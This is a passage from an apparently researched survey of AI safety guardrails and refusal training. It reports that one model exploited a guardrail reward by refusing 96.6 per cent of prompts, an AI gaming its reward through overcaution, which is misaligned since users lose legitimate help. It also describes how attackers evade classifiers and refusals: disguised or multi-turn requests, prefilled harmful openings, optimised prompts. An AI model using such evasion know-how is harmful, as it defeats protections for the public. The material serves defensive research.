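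Training Qwen3Guard Stream required a label for every token, but the Qwen team had labels only for whole replies. To find where a harmful reply became harmful, they cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token was a candidate for that point if the generative Qwen3Guard classified at least 85 per cent of the completed replies as unsafe or controversial. A harmless opening can also lead to harmful continuations, so the team then used a larger model to check whether the text up to that token was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests and every token after it got the reply's label.

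The system flags a reply only after judging two tokens in a row harmful, so one odd token doesn't raise a false alarm. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, judging partial text lowered F1 by about two points on average compared with the generative version. In 813 replies where people had marked the first harmful sentence, the system's first flag fell within that sentence about 86 per cent of the time. Written-out reasoning was harder to screen because it is long and loosely structured. When replies included it, the system caught the problem within 128 tokens in about 67 per cent of cases.

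After a flag, the system can have the answering model try again instead of ending the conversation. In one test, it deleted the most recent text after a flag and allowed up to five retries. A small Qwen3 model's share of safe replies rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

### Probes on the answering model

A linear probe costs very little because the answering model has already done most of the work. It has the same form as the probes that researchers used to look for grammar in BERT, but it runs while the model is answering. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic uses such probes to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At token t, the probe takes the model's internal vector ψₜ, from one or more layers, and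 computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the score into a probability. If the vector has 10,000 numbers, this takes about 10,000 multiplications per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion.

Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over a sliding window during training. Suppose four neighbouring tokens score −3, 5, −3 and −3. The second token alone would give a probability of 0.99, but the average score is −1, which gives 0.27. They also adjusted the loss to give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict. The opening of a harmful reply is often harmless, and a loss that treated every token equally would train the probe to classify that opening as harmful.

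Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

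Long prompts were the hardest to screen. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the result. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest score anywhere in the text, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. These worked better on long prompts, although the researchers had trained them only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

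### Whether written reasoning helps

Some recent guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, from 2025, learned to do this from about 127,000 examples with labels and explanations. Na used the same examples to train three kinds of model. Two of these can generate text, and Na trained them both with the explanations and without them. The scores are F1 averaged over 13 public test sets, which cover harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

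| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Reasoning and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | Encoder | 395 million | – | 82.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Decoder | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Reasoning made no difference to Llama and lowered T5's score by 7 points. Na gives the T5 result less weight, because mistakes early in T5's explanation may have caused further mistakes as it generated the rest. The published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had further training, scored 82.05, still slightly below the encoder.

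Na also found signs that the reasoning came after the decision. When the guardrail wrote new explanations for the same input, its majority verdict changed only about 5 per cent of the time. A probe on its internal vectors gave the harmful label a probability of about 0.67 both near the start of the explanation and at the verdict. The explanation may still help a person reviewing the decision.

The right-hand column isn't a fair comparison of architectures, since the three models also differ in size and pre-training. Na concludes only that a small encoder is good enough for these tests.

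In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. Their guardrail, CoLaGuard, first learns to write explanations from the GuardReasoner examples. Training then replaces the written steps one by one with internal vectors that the model feeds back into itself. The finished model takes six of these internal steps and writes only the verdict. The table compares 8-billion-parameter models by average F1 on ten tests of prompts and replies.

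| Model | Reasoning | F1 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 75.55 | 111 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Written | 83.77 | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard | Internal | 83.78 | 342 ms |

CoLaGuard achieves GuardReasoner's accuracy in much less time. The 8-point lead over Llama Guard 3 is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on different data and for a different policy. A fairer comparison would be with the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples with labels only. Na made this kind of comparison with smaller models.

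Sai and colleagues also varied the number of internal steps, and CoLaGuard's score rose steadily from 80.92 with none to 83.78 with all six. This shows that the finished model uses the steps. But it was trained to rely on them, so removing them would probably lower its score even if a model trained without them could do just as well. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Na's paper better tests whether reasoning is necessary, though only for small models and short, fairly simple judgements. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that combine several rules.

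### False alarms when harm is rare

A guardrail's F1 score may not show how well it performs when its developers allow very few false alarms. Na set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless items. LeanGuard then caught 44.8 per cent of the harmful items, and the reasoning guardrail caught only 10.1 per cent. The reasoning model's scores bunch near 0 and 1, so it is difficult to separate the clearest cases from the rest.

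Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate may be too high. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, LeanGuard would catch about 45 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only around 4 per cent of its flags would be right. Test sets contain a much larger share of harmful examples, so a classifier can score well on them and still flag too many harmless prompts in a real product.

### Speed and harm spread over several turns

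In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ettin encoders on about 563,000 prompts and replies from 16 language models, labeled by a vote of seven automated judges. They compared the encoders' speed with that of Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter decoder. With eight conversations in each batch, the median time was 3.6 milliseconds for the smaller encoder and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. With one conversation at a time, the medians were 15.7 and 917 milliseconds.

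How much faster encoders are than decoders depends on hardware and software as well as architecture. Jeon and colleagues used older V100 chips, whereas Sai and colleagues ran the somewhat smaller Llama Guard 3 in 111 milliseconds on an H100. In Minko and colleagues' tests on an A100, an 8-billion-parameter decoder called YuFeng-XGuard took 51 milliseconds per request and the fastest GLiNER Guard took 19. Encoders were faster in every comparison, by anywhere from under threefold to about 200-fold.

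Jeon and colleagues also tested how often the guardrails missed harmful content from four newer language models. Some tests used a single prompt for the harmful request. Others placed the request in a misleading context, built up to it gradually or split it into parts over several turns.

| How the request was made | Ettin, 150 million | Ettin, 400 million | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 30.5% missed | 13.2% missed | 61.8% missed |
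| Misleading context | 39.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Gradual approach | 33.2% | 17.6% | 74.8% |
| Split into parts | 50.6% | 11.6% | 67.1% |

The smaller encoder missed half the cases in which the request was split across turns. Jeon and colleagues gave the encoders only the final question and reply, without the earlier turns, so their experiment does not establish their claim that this is a fundamental limitation of encoders. ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens, which is enough for many complete conversations.

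The larger encoder did best on these cases, partly because it flagged more replies overall. It marked 13.4 per cent of all replies as harmful, compared with 4.8 per cent for the smaller encoder, but only 30 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with 52 per cent. The smaller encoder had the higher overall F1 score.

The test labels make all these miss rates doubtful. The labels come from two benchmarks that labelled the prompts, and Jeon and colleagues did not label the replies separately. If a model refuses a harmful request and the guardrail correctly passes the refusal, the test could count that as a miss. The reported scores also imply that fewer than 5 per cent of the test examples were labelled harmful, which is surprisingly few for benchmarks designed to provoke harmful replies.

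The training labels were uncertain too. Agreement among the seven judges, measured on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.23 overall and about 0.10 when requests were split into parts. Removing the disputed examples raised overall agreement to 0.81 but cut the training data by 45 per cent. The speed results don't depend on these labels.

### Replies, languages and policies

Small encoders fall further behind large decoders when they judge replies or multilingual text. Minko and colleagues compared the largest GLiNER Guard with much bigger decoders by their F1 scores for harmful items on the safety test Aegis 2.0 and the multilingual safety test PolyGuard.

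| Model | Parameters | Aegis prompts | Aegis replies | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | 209 million | 79.8 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.2 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 82.2 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

GLiNER Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on three of the four tests with a fortieth of the parameters. But it trailed the best decoder by 20 points on multilingual replies, possibly in part because it was trained on at most 384 tokens at a time and so had little training on long replies. The comparison cannot show whether a larger encoder trained on more multilingual text would have the same weakness. GLiNER Guard also finds personal data, such as names and addresses, in the same pass.

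Differences between safety policies can matter as much as differences between models. Qwen3Guard labels content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the setting or the rules in force. The Qwen team created this label by training stricter and looser versions of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then marking the cases where they disagreed. A developer can treat controversial content as either safe or unsafe. The table shows how that choice alone changes the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score on three prompt classification tests.

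| Test | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

These swings of 12 to 15 points are much larger than the 1.5-point difference between Na's encoder and label-only Llama. A guardrail can score badly on a public test because it applies a different policy, so a developer's best guide is a test labelled under the policy the product will use. Qwen3Guard's published averages use the better setting for each test, which gives it an advantage over models with only one setting.

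A guardrail's verdicts can also serve as a reward in training, but the model being trained may exploit them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward given only when Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its reply safe. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe replies when the model answered without reasoning rose from 64.7 to 100 per cent, according to a separate classifier. The model achieved this mainly by refusing more often, with its refusal rate rising from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent. When the researchers added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate dropped to 5.3 per cent and 98.1 per cent of replies were still safe.

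### Combining designs in a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on some cases. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the cheap one passes on a share s, the average cost is

c₁ + s × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10 per cent of them to a second classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier, so the cascade needed about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on everything. The small model accounted for 77 per cent of the cascade's compute, and replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that share. The final system, which also had a probe in its second stage, used an eighth as much compute as the first cascade. It used less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier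 that Cunningham and colleagues had started with, partly because they had also switched to newer and more efficient models.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, which uses less compute, because its flags only trigger another check. If it passes on 10 per cent of exchanges and the second stage flags one in 200 of those, the system flags 0.05 per cent overall. Cunningham and colleagues measured this overall rate when they ran the final system in the background on real traffic. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38 per cent.

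However, the second stage cannot catch anything the first misses. If the first stage catches 98 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 per cent of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93 per cent. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low.

Kramár and colleagues' system uses two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar advantage across a range of computing budgets. The combination helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests the two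 make different mistakes.

A cascade of classifiers doesn't always outperform its stronger member alone. Minko and colleagues put a small encoder, GLiNER Guard, in front of YuFeng-XGuard and sent YuFeng-XGuard the cases where the encoder's confidence was below a set threshold. The table gives F1 scores on PolyGuard.

| Prompts passed on | Replies passed on | F1 for prompts | F1 for replies |
|---|---|---|---|
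| None | None | 66.2 | 49.1 |
| 43% | 35% | 77.4 | 65.0 |
| 62% | 58% | 81.1 | 70.2 |
| All | All | 85.8 | 79.2 |

Even when the encoder passed more than half the cases to the second stage, the cascade performed well below the large decoder. The encoder seems to have made many confident mistakes on this multilingual test, and those never reached the second stage. The savings were also modest, since a cascade saves much computation only if the first stage can settle most cases by itself.

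### Deliberate evasion

People who want harmful answers may disguise a request or ask for a disguised reply. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and some disguised replies looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier that reads both together. When they invited people to try to break the safeguards, the rate of serious failures fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. With so few failures, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

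Disguising text to evade a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. On graduate-level science questions, one evasion method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent. The difference is a concern because attackers may find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's systems. None of them found a single method that made the final system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the main testing programme had found such methods against the first cascade, but only with considerable effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

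## Generation order and the depth of refusal training

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, whereas a guardrail classifier checks the model's text from outside. The training uses example refusals or preference data that ranks refusals above harmful replies. How deep this training goes depends partly on the order in which the model writes. A decoder like GPT writes from left to right and can't revise earlier tokens, so its first few tokens largely determine whether a reply is a refusal. A model can therefore pass ordinary tests even if refusal training has changed little more than how it chooses those tokens.

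### Why the first tokens decide

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with a cooperative opening 70 per cent of the time, and then gives a harmful answer in 90 per cent of those cases, for an overall rate of 63 per cent. If refusal training cuts the rate of cooperative openings to 0.1 per cent but doesn't change what follows them, the overall rate falls to 0.09 per cent. The model then looks safe in any test where it generates its own opening, but it still gives a harmful answer 90 per cent of the time when someone else supplies a cooperative one.

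The training loss favours this partial solution. Suppose the example refusal is "I cannot help with that." The table gives invented probabilities for a base model that has just read a harmful request.

| Token | Probability before | Loss | Probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| cannot | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| help | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| with | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
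| that | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The losses add up to 8.6 before training, and the first two tokens account for 6.9 of that. Changing only those two lowers the total to 1.8. The base model already predicts the other tokens fairly well because pre-training text contains many refusals, which tend to continue in the same way.

The size of each update follows the same pattern. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The slope is −0.98 for "cannot" but only −0.2 for "with", so the opening gets much larger updates.

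*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem that covers both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. If the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, those tokens contribute at most order √ε to the gradient, and this bound continues to hold during training if the steps are small enough. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already attributed shallow refusals to gradients being concentrated on early tokens.

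The theorem's assumption is stronger than the evidence supports. Lyu and colleagues found that in two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1. At 0.5 the slope is still half its maximum. The theorem therefore explains why training favours the opening, but not why later tokens change so little.

### Measuring the depth of refusals

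Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first tested how much a refusal's opening words alone could reduce harmful answers. They gave base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The developers' safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma had rates of 0 and 2.1 per cent, so the five-word opening reduced harmful answers about as much as the full safety training. The safety-trained models also began over 96 per cent of their replies with one of two or three stock phrases.

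The researchers then measured where fine-tuning had changed the models. They paired each instruction with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. At each position k in the answer, they compared the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's:

KL at position k = Σᵥ π(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) log [π(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / ρ(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

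Here x is the instruction, y is the harmful answer, π is the fine-tuned model, ρ is the base model and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the divergence used in the KL penalty, computed at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few positions than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the fine-tuned model predicted the next token much like the base model.

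In practice, refusals can fail when the model does not generate the start of its own answer. The fine-tuned Llama almost never gave harmful answers to plain requests, but it continued a harmful answer 42.1 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens, and 57.0 per cent of the time when given the first 40.

Qi and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on replies it has written itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings hardly ever come up, so it gets almost no training in how to continue from one. The KL penalty probably adds to the problem, because changing the later tokens would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

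### Training a model to recover midway

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful reply h, and a refusal r that starts abruptly at that point. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss, averaged over the examples, is

loss = −α log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − (1 − α) log π(y′ | x′), with α = 0.2

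The second term trains the model on harmless instructions x′ and its own earlier answers y′, so that it keeps answering such instructions as before. The harmful tokens are only context, and the model is not trained to predict them.

They further fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such sets, each containing a request, a harmful reply and a refusal. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to the 330 instructions under different kinds of attack.

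| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Requests optimised to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, the share of the model's answers that an automated judge preferred fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. However, the optimised requests still succeeded about half as often as before, and Qi and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt to the method.

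### Limits of recovery training

One weakness is length. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text already in place. Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time at 500 tokens, depending on the test set. The same model without it refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time, so the training helped well beyond the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues had used, but its effect faded. Claude Sonnet 4, a strong model at the time, refused less than a quarter of the time at 100 tokens. (The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that turned harmless without one of those phrases would count as a failure.)

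Another weakness is that harmful text can appear later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues tested replies that began with a refusal and then turned harmful. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat further in three ways and measured how often it continued the harmful content after 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Later on, 25 tokens | Later on, 100 tokens |
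|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The middle row is the method of Qi and colleagues, which carried over only partly to harmful text that appeared later in a reply that had begun safely. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues placed harmful text at 32 random points in each example refusal, chose the point where the model was most likely to continue rather than refuse, and trained it to refuse from there. This nearly closed the gap for later text and did about as well as the older method when the harmful text came at the start. So whether the model has learned to turn away from harmful text at any point in a reply matters more than how many tokens the training protects.

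Preference training can also reach further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

A different approach lets the model retract text it has already written. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a decoder to write a special reset token after unsafe text, which tells the system to discard the reply and start again. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more efficient version, in which the model names the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back, so the rest of the reply can stay.

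Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. Chat models receive a marker at the start of their turn, and refusals in training come straight after it. The researchers insert this marker again partway through a reply, typically every 100 tokens, and let the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the model refuses there, the system stops the reply. This restored refusal rates to above 95 per cent on most well-trained models. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors at the inserted marker did better, with close to 100 per cent at every length tested. The vectors evidently held the information that the text was harmful, although the models did not use it in ordinary generation. Like token-by-token screening, this defence works only where the developer runs the model, because anyone running downloaded weights can leave the marker out.

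None of these methods has settled the matter. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), from June, still describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge.

### Refusals when there is no fixed first token

Masked diffusion models can fill in a reply in any order, so the first token a model chooses may end up anywhere in it. The problem still occurs in these models, but in a slightly different form. Most of the evidence for this comes from LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), both released in 2025.

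In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the KL divergence measurement on LLaDA with 150 harmful prompts, but by generation step instead of position in the text. They filled in harmful answers either from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. In all three cases, the fine-tuned model differed strongly from the base model in the earliest steps, but the difference quickly faded.

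In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated when a model fixes a token from where the token goes. They tracked the words "sorry" and "can't", which appear in most of LLaDA's refusals. Both models most often had these words as their top prediction within the first 8 per cent of steps and roughly the first 8 per cent of positions.

To test whether early choices steer the outcome, the researchers fixed a phrase in the reply before generation began. The phrase was a refusal for the base models and an agreement to help for the fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe replies, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

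| Place of the phrase | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal | LLaDA fine-tuned, agreement | Dream fine-tuned, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the reply | 7.7% | 10.9% | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| A quarter of the way in | 35.1% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 41.9% | 60.4% | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The first column mirrors the result for Llama and Gemma, where a refusal at the start made a base model behave almost as if it had safety training. A decoder has no equivalent of the bottom row, because it would have written most of the reply before reaching that point. A phrase near the end still had a large effect in LLaDA, because the model could fit the rest of the reply to it, but the effect in Dream was small. Wang and colleagues conclude that choices made early in generation matter wherever they fall in the reply, but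 in their results position also matters a great deal.

Their next experiment varied the timing by fixing "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if either word was the model's top prediction for some position. For the base models, doing this in the first few steps made replies safer, but doing it after step 8 had little effect. Part of that decline may have occurred because the researchers changed nothing when neither word was the top prediction, so late interventions may have been rarer as well as weaker. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, avoided this problem by forcing "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's reply at various steps, and they also found that earlier was better.

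### Refusal signals that fade

Wang and colleagues also looked for refusal signals during the generation of replies that turned out unsafe. They compiled a set of words that fine-tuning had made more likely after harmful prompts, and counted a signal whenever one of these words was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions. They then checked whether the model fixed such a word in place, and how many steps in a row the signal lasted before it did.

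| Replies | Signal appeared | Model fixed a refusal word | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The 98 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because one appearance at one of 16 positions is enough to count, and Dream's word set includes "really" and "information". The researchers removed words that were also common in harmless replies, but they checked this using programming problems, where such words would be rare anyway. The signal's duration is better evidence. It lasted about three times as long or more in safe replies, so the usual failure seems to be that other words displace the refusal words before the model fixes its choice.

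Li and colleagues describe the same competition within a single step. When a request was disguised, refusal and agreement words both had high probabilities in LLaDA's deeper layers, at different positions. The standard procedure of keeping the most confident predictions tended to favour agreement. Choosing at random which predictions to keep made replies safer but less fluent.

If refusal signals fade, a natural remedy is to lock them in early. Wang and colleagues do this when refusal words outweigh words of agreement for three steps in a row near the start. The method needs no training and barely affected scores in mathematics and news classification, but the safety gains were modest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, LLaDA's unsafe replies fell from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent and Dream's from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent. The improvement would probably have been larger if nearly every unsafe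 reply had contained a usable refusal signal. Neither capability test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a bias towards refusal words is most likely to do harm.

### The dispute over middle tokens

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) also fixed phrases in LLaDA's replies, but they found that the harm increased as the phrase moved later, up to the 160th token. After an agreeable opening, the model often went back to refusing.

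Wang and colleagues placed the same words at every position, whereas Xie and colleagues used general agreement at the start of the reply and, further on, wording from the middle of a set of instructions. The result from Xie and colleagues may therefore reflect the wording as much as the position. The experiment by Wang and colleagues tests position more cleanly, although a phrase such as "Sure" fits less naturally in the middle of a reply, which would weaken its effect there.

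Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA fills in text mostly from left to right, although its design doesn't require this. The average position of newly filled tokens rose almost linearly with the number of steps, for both harmless and harmful prompts. The tokens filled in early are therefore mostly those near the start of the text, which helps explain why LLaDA's refusals look so much like a decoder's. This order also limits attackers who can only write a prompt. An automated search for prompts that produced a chosen phrase succeeded 33 per cent of the time at the first token and 2 per cent at the thirtieth.

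To fix this, they trained refusals into the middle of the reply, between the 20th and 60th tokens, each followed by a token that ends the text. Averaged over eight attacks on one set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies fell from about 73 to 7 per cent. The same training at the start of the reply lowered it only to about 30 per cent. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The middle of a reply is therefore a useful place to train a refusal, whether or not it is the most sensitive one.

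### A2D: an end token in every gap

A2D (any-order, any-step defence) does not choose a place at all. Jeung and colleagues kept the usual training task for masked diffusion models and changed the correct answers. If a reply is harmless, the model has to restore the hidden tokens as before. If it is harmful, the right answer in every gap is the end token, which normally marks the end of a text:

harmless reply: loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

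harmful reply: loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(end | x̃)

Here t is the random masking rate, both sums run over the hidden positions, and x̃ is the request together with the partly hidden reply. For a harmful reply of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.9 leaves about 10 tokens visible, much as early in generation, and the model must predict the end token at the other 90 positions. A rate of 0.1 leaves about 90 visible, as near the end of generation, and the model must predict the end token at the remaining 10.

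The training data, about 30,000 examples, also included refusals and other safe replies to harmful requests, and the model had to restore these replies as normal. Including them teaches the model to respond to harmful content in the reply, not only to an alarming request.

Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to models that already had safety training. The table gives the share of LLaDA's replies that were harmful. The middle column shows results for a version trained to write ordinary refusals to harmful requests from the same collection.

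| Test | Original | Ordinary refusals | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 14.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 77.5% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Requests disguised as another task | 56.5% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| Harmful opening in place | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| Attack designed for diffusion models | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| Average | 60.2% | 51.5% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusals helped with plain requests but did almost nothing in the fourth and fifth tests, where harmful text was already part of the reply. A2D was strongest in those two tests. Its remaining failures were mostly disguised requests, where the harm is hard to recognise. On Dream, the average fell from 40.2 to 2.8 per cent. The protection also held when the researchers changed the order of generation, although the rate for reworded requests on LLaDA varied from 8.8 per cent when it wrote from right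 to left to 22.5 per cent when it wrote from left to right.

The effect on capability was small. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general knowledge and reasoning and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics and science, but rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. The effect seems to have been small because the signal was the end token. In a comparison of possible signals, the score on a broad knowledge test was 63.2 with the end token, 60.5 with a symbol the model had never seen in training, and 55.7 with the word "the". Models already use the end token to fill unused space, so learning to write it in more places has little effect on their other abilities.

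It is less clear whether A2D makes models refuse too much. It caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On 70 longer requests of the same kind, the paper claims the highest compliance for A2D, but LLaDA answered 55.7 per cent before the training and 47.1 per cent after it, or six fewer requests. A newer version of LLaDA answered six more after the training. With so few prompts, these changes may be due to chance. A more certain drawback is that the end token comes with no explanation, so the user may get a blank reply or one that stops abruptly.

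The probability of the end token can also warn of harmful output during generation. It is high from the start for openly harmful requests, and it jumps partway through if a reply turns harmful. Stopping whenever the end token's probability in the first gap exceeded 0.9 made refusals six times as fast on the newer LLaDA. It also wrongly stopped 1.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests.

### What carries over from decoders

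The diagnosis carries over well, because in both families refusal training mainly changes the first choices a model makes, and later choices follow them. Those first choices are normally final. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, tracked tokens in LLaDA whose internal vectors looked harmful when the model fixed them. In successful attacks, 80 per cent of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later.

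The principle behind recovery training carries over too, since A2D also shows the model part of a harmful reply and trains it to stop, but the training itself has to be redone. A decoder's unfinished reply is always an opening, so a 100-token reply can break off at only 100 points. A masked diffusion model may have to complete a reply from any subset of its 100 tokens. There are about 10³⁰ such subsets, and examples that recover from a harmful opening cover almost none of them, whereas random masking samples from the whole range. The form of the refusal also has to change, because a sentence of apology needs several free positions in a row, while an end token needs only one.

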